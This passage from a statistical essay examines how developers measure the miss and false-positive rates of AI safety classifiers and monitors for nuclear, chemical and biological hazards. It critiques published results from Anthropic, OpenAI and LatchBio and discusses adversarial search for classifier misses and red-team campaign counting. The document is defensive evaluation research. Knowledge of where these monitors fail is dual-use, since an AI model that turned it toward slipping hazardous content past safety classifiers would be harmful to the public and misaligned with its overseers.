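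The miss rate is better supported because it was measured on more items. The company did not claim a maximum miss rate, and the data would not have supported a strict one. With 12 misses in about 231 prompts, the true miss rate on such prompts is at least 3% at 95% confidence, so this classifier would fail the 2% limit in the running example.

All of this depends on the labels being correct. Each prompt's reference label was the one Anthropic intended when it generated the prompt from NNSA's examples. The company ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which confirmed that the scores matched the intended labels. NNSA's staff are probably as well qualified for this as anyone, but they could already see the verdicts they were confirming. Anthropic doesn't report how often two reviewers agreed.

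The classifier and its test also have a common origin. Anthropic built the classifier from a list of risk indicators that NNSA drew up and was free to share outside the government. If the list leaves out a kind of hazard, perhaps because the details are classified, the classifier will probably miss it, and the test prompts probably won't include it.

After NNSA's feedback, Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the cycle. It does not say whether the published figures come from prompts generated after the last revision. If the prompts were generated earlier, the developers had already seen the test when they revised the classifier, and neither bound in the table holds.

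Anthropic has since run the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic and reports that it works well there. Its first piece of evidence is that the classifier caught deliberately concerning prompts from the company's own testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic gives no count, so this shows only that the classifier catches some prompts of that kind. If it had reported that the classifier caught all of 59 such prompts, for example, the result would have supported an upper bound of 5% on the miss rate for them.

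When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about those events. A later step, which summarises flagged conversations together, correctly classed them as harmless. The classifier therefore produces false positives on real traffic, although the two steps combined may produce far fewer. Developers should say whether a published false-positive rate describes the classifier alone or both steps.

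### Chemistry exams and ordinary traffic

Sharma and colleagues tested their 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers on benign text, including ordinary traffic, graduate-level questions from GPQA, and chemistry questions from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. The classifiers flagged 26.05% of the GPQA questions and 1.50% of the MMLU questions.

The paper reports the rates of 26.05% and 1.50% without the number of questions behind them. If each question counted once, the first rate requires at least 119 questions and the second at least 133, because no smaller set gives a fraction that rounds to those figures. In that case, the intervals for the two rates are no wider than those in the table.

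| Benign text | Items | Measured rate | Two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai conversations (extra refusals) | 5,000 | 0.38% | 0.23% to 0.59% |
| Users' chemistry queries (extra blocks) | 1,000 | 3.4% | 2.4% to 4.7% |
| MMLU chemistry questions | at least 133 | 1.50% | 0.2% to 5.3% at the widest |
| GPQA chemistry questions | at least 119 | 26.05% | 18% to 35% at the widest |

Even with the smallest possible sets, the difference between the two exams is too large to be due to chance. The difference between the MMLU questions and users' own chemistry queries could be due to chance, because their intervals overlap.

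Sharma and colleagues suggest that distinguishing between pieces of complex technical content takes an understanding of chemistry that the classifier may lack. They report that larger classifiers generally flagged fewer exam questions than smaller ones that were equally good at blocking attacks. This is reasonable evidence that capability plays a part, but the comparison held robustness at 20%, whereas the finished system blocked more than 95% of attacks in the main test. The advantage of larger classifiers may shrink at the stricter setting that users would face.

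The 0.38% rate on Claude.ai corresponds to 19 conversations in 5,000. Its one-sided upper bound is 0.56%, so the sample is not quite enough to show that the rate is below the running example's 0.5%. The paper's 95% intervals for both traffic figures use the Wald formula. This causes little error with 19 events, for which the Wald interval would run from 0.21% to 0.55%.

More importantly, both traffic figures are increases over the model's own refusal rate. The language model declined to answer 3.6% of the 1,000 chemistry queries, and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%. The classifiers may also have flagged some or all of the queries that the model refused, so their own flag rate could be anywhere between 3.4% and 7.0%. Users of this system notice only the extra blocks, but a developer who put the same classifiers in front of a more permissive model might see the higher rate.

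Nobody appears to have labelled the blocked items one by one. A language model picked out the chemistry queries from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and the false-positive rate counts every blocked query as an error. If a few of the 34 blocked queries were hazardous, that rate is slightly too high. A chemist spending five minutes on each query could check all 34 in less than three hours.

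Sharma and colleagues also used WildChat as one of two collections for setting their thresholds. They allowed an increase of at most 0.5% in false positives on its multi-turn conversations and a rate of at most 5% on its single-turn ones. The 3.4% may therefore be slightly optimistic. The Claude.ai sample was not used to set the thresholds, so its result does not carry this risk of bias.

The corresponding figure for misses comes from 5,681 attack attempts of kinds held out from training, of which the guarded system refused more than 95%. All the attempts target the same ten questions about chemical weapons, a small sample of what a weapon-maker might ask. Treating the attempts as independent, despite these shared questions, would give an upper bound of about 5.5% on the share that succeeds. Language models graded the attempts, and counted one as successful only if the answer covered at least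 a quarter of the topics that an unguarded model would cover. The 95% describes the whole system's resistance to attacks on those ten questions, so it is not an estimate of how often the classifiers miss hazardous chemistry in general.

### What a refusal rate on traffic measures

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026), the successor to that work, reports that its new system would have refused 0.05% of queries in production traffic. The figure comes from running the system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, in which a classifier records its verdicts without acting on them.

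This is a flag rate. If a share π of queries is hazardous, and the system has a miss rate m and a false-positive rate f, then

flag rate = π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f.

The system flagged about 50 of every 100,000 queries, but that single number cannot determine three unknowns. All 50 could have been real attempts to get weapons information, or none of them. To separate the unknowns, someone has to read the flagged queries and decide which were hazardous, and the paper's main text does not describe such a check.

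Still, even without labels, an unchecked flag rate puts an upper limit on the false-positive rate, f. False flags can't outnumber all flags, so f is at most the flag rate divided by 1 − π, which is close to the flag rate itself when hazards are rare. The system's false-positive rate on this traffic was therefore no more than about 0.05%, apart from sampling error. The main text gives no query count, but a month of traffic to a popular model probably includes millions of queries, which would make the sampling error tiny. This is better evidence than most test sets can offer that ordinary users will seldom meet a false alarm.

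The overall rate of 0.05% is much weaker evidence about chemists. If one query in 1,000 resembled a GPQA chemistry question and the system flagged a quarter of those, they would contribute only 0.025 percentage points, half of the overall rate. Specialists could therefore be facing frequent refusals without raising the overall rate above 0.05%. According to the paper, its probe, a small classifier that reads the language model's internal activations, flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, but the main text gives no rate for such requests.

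About misses, the flag rate gives no information, since a system that never flagged anything would have a rate of zero.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier system's 0.38%, which they describe as a refusal rate although it was an increase in refusals. The earlier figure was also calculated over conversations rather than queries, and it came from classifiers that covered only chemical weapons and guarded a different model. The same paper reports a more comparable figure, a refusal rate of 0.073% on production traffic for its own version of the previous design. The rate fell by about a third from that figure, compared with almost nine-tenths from 0.38%. Two intermediate designs in the paper had lower rates than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

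The paper measures robustness by the number of serious vulnerabilities paid testers found per thousand attempts. It counts a vulnerability as serious if the attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Rate per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 |

The final system's measured rate is almost four times lower than the previous design's, but it is based on only one discovered vulnerability. The upper bound on the final system's rate is 0.024 per thousand, which is above the previous design's measured rate. If the final system were no better than the previous one, testers would still have found at most one vulnerability about 12% of the time. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but each tester makes many, so the real uncertainty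 is larger. The results are consistent with an improvement but don't establish one. The rate is also not a miss rate, because its denominator includes every attempt, however clumsy.

### OpenAI's biology monitor

OpenAI publishes some classifier results in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. The card for *ChatGPT agent*, a model that can carry out tasks on a computer, describes two tiers of protection. A fast classifier first checks whether content concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model, which OpenAI calls a monitor, checks whether the content would help someone make a biological weapon or gives detailed help with dual-use work.

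| | Recall | Precision | F1 | Test items | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | 0.960 | 0.737 | 0.834 | Resemble production traffic | Synthetic |
| Reasoning monitor | 0.838 | 0.647 | 0.730 | Deliberately difficult | Biology experts |

The card gives no item counts and no intervals for these results. (It also lists a "system reliability" above 99.9% for both tiers, which presumably means that the software runs when it should, and a hurried reader could mistake it for accuracy.)

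The smallest test that fits both the monitor's recall of 0.838 and its precision of 0.647 has 105 hazardous items, of which the monitor would have caught 88 while wrongly flagging 48 benign ones. Catching 31 of 37 hazardous items would give the same recall, but no whole number of false flags would then give the same precision. The measured miss rate is 16.2%. If each item counted once, the upper bound on the true rate is therefore at most 23%, and it would be 18% with ten times as many items.

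The false-positive rate can't be calculated in a similar way, because the card does not give the number of benign items the monitor classified. The monitor made about 46 false flags for every 100 hazardous items. Its false-positive rate was therefore about 46% if hazardous and benign items were equally common, and about 11% if there were four benign items for each hazardous one.

The choice of items affects both rates. OpenAI included cases that a previous version of the monitor had missed, along with borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual-use biology. A classifier's miss rate looks too low when the hazardous test items come from its own flags, and too high when they come from its misses. The 16.2% therefore probably overstates the miss rate for ordinary hazardous requests, by an unknown amount. The overstatement would be smaller if OpenAI had also used those old misses to improve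 the monitor.

This is the only result in this section for which the developer reports that subject experts labelled every item by hand. In the card, the developer also describes the labels as "cross calibrated", which suggests that the experts compared their standards, but reports no agreement coefficient or count of disputed items. Either figure would be most useful for borderline items. Elsewhere in the card, the developer acknowledges that experts do not fully agree on dual-use technologies and that policy boundaries may conflict with their assessments. If two experts disagreed on a tenth of the test items, the monitor's miss rate could change by several percentage points depending on whose labels were used.

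OpenAI chose the topic classifier's threshold to reach at least 95% recall, then reported 96.0% recall. If it used the same items for both steps, the reported figure partly reflects how the threshold was chosen. The labels are also synthetic, so the figure measures agreement with whatever process produced them. This is less of a concern than it would be for hazard labels, because judging whether a text is about biology is much easier than judging whether it is hazardous.

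A hazardous answer can reach the user if either tier misses it, because the monitor only sees text that the topic classifier recognises as biology. Multiplying the two tiers' recalls gives 80%, but this is an unreliable estimate of their combined recall. The tests used different items, and text about making a pathogen is probably easier to recognise as biology than the average biology text.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeats the figures unchanged and explains that the company did no additional testing of these protections because it was using the same models. In March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) referred readers to the GPT-5 card for its biology safeguards. The old results remain valid for an unchanged monitor's skill on the same test items. But the monitor classifies the language model's answers, and a newer model may write differently, so the old miss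 rate carries over only if the new model's hazardous answers are as easy to recognise as the old model's.

The GPT-5 card contains two new results about the monitor. In one exercise, outside testers submitted 277 reports of successful attacks, which OpenAI sorted into six groups. OpenAI reviewed ten examples from each group and found that the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60. It judged that the other two were automatic grading errors and contained nothing hazardous to block.

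If the company is right that the two disputed items were not hazardous, the monitor missed none of 58 hazardous items, and the upper bound on its miss rate is 5.0%. If they were hazardous, it missed two of 60, and the bound is 10%. The company's judgement may well be right. But if it looked closely only at the two items that counted against the monitor, it used discrepant resolution, which the FDA warns about, and some of the 58 successes could be grading errors too. The ten examples in each group also share a technique, so the 60 items provide less information than 60 independent ones would.

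In another exercise for the same card, three of 46 reports contained information that OpenAI considered practically useful for weapons development, and the monitor would have blocked all three. With no misses in three reports, the upper bound on the monitor's miss rate is 63%.

The card's section on factual errors also describes rechecking only disagreements. Human checkers agreed with the company's automatic grader on 75% of claims. Staff then inspected the disagreements, found that the grader tended to be right, and took this as a reason to trust it.

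The GPT-5.4 card reports a compliance rate more precisely than the evidence supports. OpenAI labelled a sample of new answers automatically and estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy. Even if every label were correct, justifying the last digit would take about seven billion conversations. Labelling errors are a larger problem. If the model never harassed anyone but the labeller wrongly marked one harmless answer in 2,000 as harassment, the measured violation rate would be 0.05%, slightly more than the card's 0.0466%. OpenAI uses these estimates mainly to look for large changes between models, which a steady labelling error affects less.

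### An outside test with 73 tasks

Outside testers can be more open about their counts. In August 2026 LatchBio published *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, which tested six openly available safety classifiers on 33 hazardous and 40 routine biology tasks from the company's own benchmark. Each classifier labelled every task three times, and the majority label counted. The next table gives results for three of the six, with counts calculated from the published percentages where necessary and two-sided 95% intervals added.

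| Classifier | Hazardous tasks missed, of 33 | Interval | Routine tasks refused, of 40 | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 8 (24%) | 11% to 42% | 22 (55%) | 38% to 71% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 25 (76%) | 58% to 89% | 11 (28%) | 15% to 44% |
| Nemotron | 30 (91%) | 76% to 98% | 5 (12%) | 4% to 27% |

The intervals are very wide, but the test is large enough to support its main conclusion, because showing that a classifier is bad takes far fewer items than showing that it is good. Even Llama Guard 4, which missed the fewest items (8 of 33), has a miss rate of at least 12% on such tasks at 95% confidence. A classifier with a true miss rate of 2% would almost never miss 8 of 33 by chance.

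The test can't rank the classifiers precisely or show that the best one does much better than chance. Llama Guard 4 flagged 76% of the hazardous tasks and 55% of the routine ones. A classifier that couldn't distinguish hazardous tasks from routine ones would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in ten.

Overall accuracy is again misleading. A classifier called Shieldstral outputs a score, and LatchBio tried every possible threshold. The most accurate threshold accepted all 73 items, so it caught nothing, yet it was correct on 40 of them (55%), compared with 37 for gpt-oss-safeguard. LatchBio also reports an overall accuracy of about 28% for Nemotron, but the two rates it publishes for that classifier imply about 52%, so at least one of the three figures is wrong or measures something else.

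The company LatchBio ran this study on a benchmark it built, and does not report whether experts agreed on which tasks are hazardous. It acknowledges that some of these classifiers were not designed for such tasks. Four of the six used their own general categories of harm, and only two received a written biosecurity policy. The tasks also included long data files, such as genetic sequences, which chat users may seldom paste in. The rates therefore describe these 73 tasks and others like them, and do not show how often the classifiers would miss a plainly worded request.

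### What the developers disclose

The next table lists what each publication gives a reader who wants to check its rates.

| Result | Item count | Interval | Reference label | Agreement between labellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: nuclear classifier | "Hundreds" | No | Intended label, confirmed by NNSA | No |
| Sharma and colleagues, 2025: exam questions | Not with the rates | No | All questions treated as benign | No |
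| Sharma and colleagues, 2025: traffic and chemistry queries | 5,000 and 1,000 | Yes (Wald) | Every extra refusal treated as unwanted | No |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2026: traffic | Not in the main text | Not in the main text | None | No |
| OpenAI: topic classifier | No | No | Synthetic | No |
| OpenAI: reasoning monitor | No | No | Biology experts | "Cross calibrated", no figure |
| LatchBio: six classifiers | 33 and 40 | No | Benchmark's own categories | No |

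The last column matters most for specialist text because larger samples do not correct wrong labels. The monitor's 16.2% could be mostly real misses or mostly items that a second biologist would have called benign.

Secrecy is a good reason for withholding some of this information, including the test prompts. OpenAI's public card leaves out details that could help attackers, though the company keeps a fuller internal report, and NNSA cannot publish classified indicators. But an attacker would be unlikely to benefit from learning that a test had 231 hazardous items and 80 benign ones, or that two experts disagreed on 14 of them. The same OpenAI card gives participant numbers and 95% intervals for an experiment on whether the model helped novices answer questions about biological weapons, so OpenAI apparently does not consider such figures dangerous in themselves.

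## When test items are dependent or unlike real use

A count of test items supports a bound on the error rate only if the items are independent random draws from the population the claim covers. Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025) state in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* that the usual classifier metrics assume that all items come independently from one distribution and that the classifier's verdict on one item does not depend on its verdict on another. Few test sets for specialist text fully meet these assumptions, because experts write many questions from a few templates, language models generate others, and real users ask about things that neither included.

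### Items that come in groups

Suppose the developer of the chemistry classifier collects 60 hazardous questions from chemists and writes ten versions of each, which gives 600 items. If the classifier misses one version of a question, it will probably miss others, so a tenth version adds much less information than a new question.

The within-group correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between groups. At a correlation of 0, versions of one question are no more alike than versions of different questions. At 1, the classifier gets all ten right or all ten wrong. With m items in each group,

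design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The design effect is the factor by which grouping increases the variance of the measured error rate. Anglin explains that it comes from survey research, where many respondents may live in the same neighbourhood. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7, and the 600 items count as about 162 independent ones. If the classifier catches all 600, a developer who ignores the grouping will report an upper bound of 0.5%, but the bound for 162 independent items is 1.8%.

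Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns that this substitution is only a rough guide, because the design effect describes variance, while the exact bound needs a whole number of independent trials. Kaur recommends modelling the grouping directly, for example with a beta-binomial model, which gives each group its own error rate and assumes these rates follow a beta distribution. The next table compares the two methods for 600 items in 60 groups with no misses.

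| Assumed correlation | Effective sample size | Bound from effective sample size | Beta-binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 316 | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| 0.3 | 162 | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| 0.6 | 94 | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 60 | 4.9% | 4.9% |

The shortcut is the more conservative method here, so it is acceptable for planning. With either method, a correlation of 0.3 more than doubles the bound.

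The developer can't estimate the correlation from this test because, with no errors, the results don't vary within or between groups. The developer has to assume a value, preferably one measured on an earlier version of the classifier that missed some items of the same kind, and publish it with the bound. The last row of the table avoids this assumption by counting each group as a single item. Its 4.9% bound holds whatever the correlation, as long as the 60 original questions are independent draws.

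Writing more versions of the same questions soon stops helping. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives that a group of versions can never count as more than 1/ρ independent items, where ρ is the correlation within the group. At a correlation of 0.3, the limit is 3.3 items per question, so 60 questions are worth at most 200 independent items, even with a thousand versions of each. To certify a 0.5% error rate with ten versions per question, the developer would need about 222 original questions.

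### How strong the dependence is in practice

Measured correlations between related test items differ widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) generated 6,690 multiple-choice questions about industrial maintenance from 118 rules written by engineers, and estimated an effective sample size of about 130. The three best language models scored within one point of each other, and the differences were not statistically significant in tests that accounted for the grouping of questions by rule.

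At the other extreme, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found practically no effect in data from Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, because its users rarely submit the same prompt. None of these studies measured a safety classifier's errors, but they suggest that the correlation will be high when a few templates generate most of the items and may be negligible when many people write their own.

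Running a model several times on one item adds very little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of each item from language models were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. LatchBio was therefore right to count its 73 tasks rather than the three verdicts it collected on each.

A report can also leave unclear what it is counting. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older language model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal in four cases. If these are four of the 328 prompts, the two-sided 95% interval is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so nobody can calculate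 the rate per response.

When there are few groups, even the corrected intervals can be unreliable. *Position* (2025), a paper on small tests of language models, compared several methods on grouped questions and found that only a Bayesian model of the groups reached its stated confidence at every sample size. Anglin's correction did well in her own simulations, but it also had to account for the number of groups.

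Groups cause another problem if they are split between the training data and the test set. A classifier trained on seven versions of a question will classify the other three more easily, so its measured miss rate will understate its miss rate on questions by other chemists. Anglin advises putting all of one person's texts on the same side of the split, unless the classifier will be used only on texts by the same people. For a safety classifier, all items from the same template or source document should also stay on one side.

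### A test set from another population

Suppose one family of hazards makes up 1% of the hazardous test items but half of the hazardous items in real use, and the classifier misses every one. It has a 22% chance of passing the 149-item test without a miss, although it misses at least half of all real hazards. Kaur points out that the family's share of the test population can be arbitrarily small, so a test without a miss places no limit on the error rate in real use unless an assumption links the two populations.

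A simple assumption of this kind is that no type of hazard is more than three times as common in real use as in the population the developer sampled. The miss rate in use is then at most three times the rate in that population, so a certified miss rate of 2% becomes 6%. The developer has to defend the factor of three with evidence about real use, because the test results contain none.

Kaur also measured how closely two well-known sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, resemble 9,089 real chatbot queries. By two measures of text similarity, the prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Kaur acknowledges that this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the queries came from ordinary users and the harmful prompts are meant to resemble attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic to compare the prompts with.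 Developers can therefore draw the benign half of a safety classifier's test set from ordinary traffic, but they often have no comparable source for the hazardous half.

In recent comparisons of guard models, which are safety classifiers built from language models, results depended heavily on the test set. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that PolicyGuard-4B did well on a test of compliance with written policies but failed on a test involving AI agents, while AgentDoG-4B was strongest on the agent test and weaker on policies. The paper's own model beat a general-purpose model of the same size by 18 F1 points on one test and by 61 on another. *Poly-Guard* (2025) found that guard models' performance also varied substantially between categories of risk within its dataset.

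These are differences between test sets. To measure how much an error rate changes between a test set and deployment, a developer must also have experts label a random sample of real traffic, and few such comparisons have been published. Still, the differences between test sets are large enough that nobody should assume the difference between a test set and deployment is small.

### Which rates survive a change

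Suppose 80% of hazardous items are easy for the chemistry classifier and 20% are hard, and it misses 1% of the easy ones and 6% of the hard ones. Its overall miss rate is then 2%. The next table shows what happens if hazards become ten times rarer, and what happens if their number stays the same but half of them are hard.

| | As tested | Hazards ten times rarer | Half of hazards hard |
|---|---|---|---|
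| Miss rate | 2.0% | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| False-positive rate | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Precision | 66% | 16% | 66% |
| Share of all items flagged | 1.48% | 0.60% | 1.46% |

A change in prevalence alone alters precision, F1 and overall accuracy, but not the miss rate or the false-positive rate. A change in the mix of easy and hard items alters the miss rate, so the old bound no longer applies. The same is true of the false-positive rate if benign items become harder, for instance because more users are chemists.

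Prevalence seldom changes alone. If a new group of users sends more hazardous requests, those requests will probably also differ in kind from the old ones. A developer who publishes separate error rates for easy and hard items, or for each branch of chemistry, lets readers recalculate the overall error rate for their own mix. But certifying a limit of 2% for each of five branches requires at least 149 hazardous items per branch, or 745 in all.

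The table also shows why a developer can overlook such a change. The classifier misses 75% more hazards than before, but the share of items it flags and the precision of those flags, the two figures easiest to monitor in deployment, have hardly changed.

### Synthetic items, exam questions and new subjects

A synthetic test set is also a sample from a population, which is everything the generator would produce under the same instructions. Ten thousand synthetic items may bound the error rate on that population very tightly. That bound applies to real text only to the extent that the classifier is equally accurate on it, and the classifier may be less accurate on real text if the developer used the same generator for the training data.

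De Silva and colleagues show how misleading generated items can be. Their best model answered about 74% of the maintenance questions correctly. When they reversed a condition in the question, so that the original answer became wrong, the model still chose that answer 63% of the time. Offering ten possible answers instead of four lowered its score by 13.8 points. The task was to choose a repair rather than recognise a hazard. But a safety classifier could learn a generator's phrasing in the same way and score well without recognising what makes a text hazardous.

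Synthetic items are still useful for finding faults and covering hazards so rare that no real examples exist. The developer can check them against a smaller set that experts write without seeing the synthetic ones. If the classifier misses 1% of the synthetic items but 10% of the expert-written ones (six of 60), the synthetic miss rate does not predict the miss rate on expert-written items.

Experts produce exam questions, but these questions still differ from research text. An exam question is short, contains everything needed to answer it and has one right answer, whereas a research document may run to many pages, leave out steps that any specialist would know, and rely on other documents. Sharma and colleagues reported very different false-positive rates on exam questions and on ordinary traffic, which shows that a rate measured on one kind of text can be far from the rate on another.

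New subfields are harder to allow for, because no test set contains them until someone recognises the hazard. The developer can still calculate how much they could raise the overall miss rate. Suppose 5% of real hazards belong to subjects that the test set omits. If the classifier misses at most 2% of the others, its overall miss rate could be as high as 0.95 × 2% + 5%, or 6.9%. Most of those possible misses come from the omitted subjects, so testing more items from familiar subjects would do little to lower the total.

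The text a classifier sees also changes over time. The nuclear classifier raised false alarms during events in the Middle East because what people were discussing had changed. A random sample from August supports a claim about the error rate in August, but extending that claim to December requires a new test or a reason to think that nothing relevant has changed.

A retest can be much smaller than the original test if it only needs to detect a serious deterioration. Suppose the developer collects 59 fresh hazardous items and investigates if the classifier misses three or more. If the true miss rate has risen to 10%, the retest will trigger an investigation about 94% of the time. If the rate is still 2%, it will trigger a needless one about 11% of the time. The retest is too small to re-establish the 2% claim, which would require at least 149 items, even with no misses.

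### People who look for misses

All the bounds so far describe items that arrive at random. Someone who wants to get past a classifier can instead study how it responds, discard what fails and keep what works. A miss rate of 0.1% describes how common misses are among ordinary hazardous items, but this person needs to find only one miss. A random sample, however large, cannot bound how often such a search succeeds.

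A developer can pay skilled people to search for prompts that defeat the classifier, but has to count their attempts correctly. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each in light of the previous answers, has run one trial. A second independent trial needs a different person, or at least a fresh start that uses nothing learned before. If 59 independent campaigns all fail, the developer can claim at 95% confidence that at most 5% of such campaigns would succeed. The claim does not extend to groups with more skill, time or access to the system than the testers had.

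A failed campaign is strong evidence only if the same campaign would probably have breached a weak system. In Kaur's hypothetical example, testers breach a weak system 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time, so a failed campaign is nine times as likely with the strong system (0.9 / 0.1). If the testers would breach even the strong system 85% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.5 (0.15 / 0.10). A developer can estimate the breach rate for weak systems by running the same campaign against a known weak system. Kaur reports that laboratories often have suitable systems but almost never publish the result.

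### The stress-test bound

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari address a narrower question by proving a bound on how often a classifier passes altered versions of a hazardous item. Before the test begins, the developer declares and fixes a method that produces a finite set of variants for any item, such as rewordings from one paraphrasing program. The developer then draws truly hazardous items at random, generates the variants of each, and runs the classifier on them.

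The theorem bounds two rates. The worst-case escape rate is the share of hazardous items for which the classifier passes at least one variant. To bound it, the developer counts each such item as one failure and applies the exact binomial bound to the number of items. The average escape rate is the share of variants the classifier passes, averaged over hazardous items. For this rate, the developer picks one variant of each item at random and counts how many of those the classifier passes.

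With 300 hazardous items and no escapes, each rate is at most 1.22% if the developer gives each bound half of the 5% risk. The number of variants per item does not affect this bound. If every item has 20 variants, the classifier has judged 6,000 texts, but they come in 300 groups. A developer who treated the texts as independent would claim a bound of 0.05%, about 24 times too low.

Picking one variant per item keeps the exact binomial calculation valid, although it leaves 19 of the classifier's 20 judgements on each item unused. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari consider an alternative that averages over all variants and applies Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its true value. For 300 items, this bound adds 7.8 percentage points to the measured rate, which is far too much when escapes are rare.

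The worst-case rate grows with the number of variants. If each of 20 variants had an independent 1% chance of escaping, at least one would escape for about 18% of items. Developers can therefore compare worst-case rates only if they used the same method and number of variants. The rate also counts as escapes any variants that lost the hazard in rewording, which the classifier is right to pass. Including them makes the bound cautious, and removing them would take further expert labels.

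The bound applies only to the declared method, and Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari state that it is not a general guarantee of robustness. It does not cover texts altered in ways the method cannot produce, or texts based on a kind of hazard that the original items did not represent. It also assumes that the experts correctly identified the original items as hazardous. Within those limits it is useful, because a classifier with a low miss rate on the original items but a high escape rate on their rewordings depends too much on particular wording.

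### Using the same labels again

Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 200 hazardous items and it misses ten, a rate of 5%. The developer studies the ten, adds rules that catch them, and reruns the test. The classifier now catches all 200, and the formula gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the miss rate. But if the rules recognise only those ten texts, the miss rate on other items is still 5%, and a fresh set of 200 would produce about ten misses. The 1.5% bound is invalid because the formula assumes that the classifier was final before anyone saw the labels.

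Choosing among finished versions causes a milder form of the same error. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of the classifier, each with a true miss rate of just over 2%, and each misses items independently of the others. Each version has about a 5% chance of catching all 149 test items, so there is about a 64% chance that at least one will. A developer who reports only that version will wrongly claim a miss rate of at most 2%. Real versions share many of their misses, so the risk would be lower, though still above 5%. Choosing a threshold after seeing the results carries the same risk, unless the calculation allows for the choice.

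Testing each new version on fresh labels avoids the reuse, but the risk of a false pass still grows if the developer keeps testing until one passes, as it does when lawyers repeat an elusion test. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari mention error spending as one remedy. The developer divides the 5% risk between rounds in advance, so the first round could use 2.5%, the second 1.25% and the third 0.625%. Certifying a 2% miss rate with no misses would then take 183 items in the first round, 217 in the second and 252 in the third. The developer could instead plan in advance to use the confidence sequences described earlier.

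Keeping a test set sealed can reduce the number of labelled items needed for repeated testing. Research on adaptive data analysis, in which analysts choose each question after seeing earlier answers, examines how much those answers reveal about the data. If an outside body holds the labels, tells the developer only whether each version passed, and testing stops at the first pass, then the only information about the labels that can influence the tenth version is that the first nine failed. Allowing each of ten attempts a 0.5% risk of wrongly passing therefore keeps the total risk within 5%, and a single set of 263 hazardous items is enough to support a 2% limit on the miss rate with no misses allowed. This guarantee no longer holds once the developer learns which items a version missed.

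Any developer can study the items in a public benchmark and train on them. Kaur recommends that independent bodies maintain test sets under controlled access. Controlled access also helps with hazardous specialist text, because the test items themselves may be dangerous to publish.

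## Getting more from few expert labels: methods and a worked test plan

New labels for every test are expensive, so statisticians have developed several designs that get more information from each label. Most of these designs improve an estimate of the error rate much more than they improve a certified bound on it.

### Sampling where misses are likely

The chemistry classifier's unflagged pool contains 20 misses among 98,525 items, so a random sample is almost entirely harmless text. Misses are more likely among items that scored just below the threshold. In stratified sampling, the developer divides the pool into strata by score, has experts label a larger share of the strata near the threshold, and weights the results to match the pool's true proportions. If experts label one item in ten from a stratum, each miss they find there counts as ten.

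Wei and colleagues recommend this design to platforms that have to report recall. A poor score makes the design less efficient but cannot bias the estimate, because a person still judges every sampled item. The developer has to draw at random from every stratum, including the least promising. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) also favours items that are more likely to be errors within each stratum, again using weights to compensate. The ideal sample would contain only errors, but drawing it would require already having the labels.

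Stratified sampling can save many labels when misses are fairly common. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a model that searches notes of a central bank's talks with firms for the few paragraphs about wages, with recall of about 95%. With 60 paragraphs from each of ten strata, the recall estimates had a spread of 0.014, compared with 0.034 under random sampling. If these figures are standard deviations, a random sample would need about six times as many labels to be as precise.

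The weights cause problems when misses are rarer. Suppose the developer of the chemistry classifier has reviewed all the flagged items, and experts then label 1,000 unflagged items from each of two strata.

| Stratum | Items | True misses | Items labelled | Weight of each miss found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores just below the threshold | 2,000 | 15 | 1,000 | 2 |
| All lower scores | 96,525 | 5 | 1,000 | 96.5 |

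About 95% of the time, the experts find none of the five low-scoring misses, and the developer estimates a miss rate of about 1.5%. Otherwise they find at least one, and each adds 96.5 misses to the estimated total. Finding just one raises the estimated rate to about 10%. The estimates average out at the correct 20 misses, but the rate the developer reports can depend heavily on a single label. The low-scoring stratum accounts for about 97% of the variance, so the best split would give it about 80% of the labels, even though it seems the least likely place to find misses.

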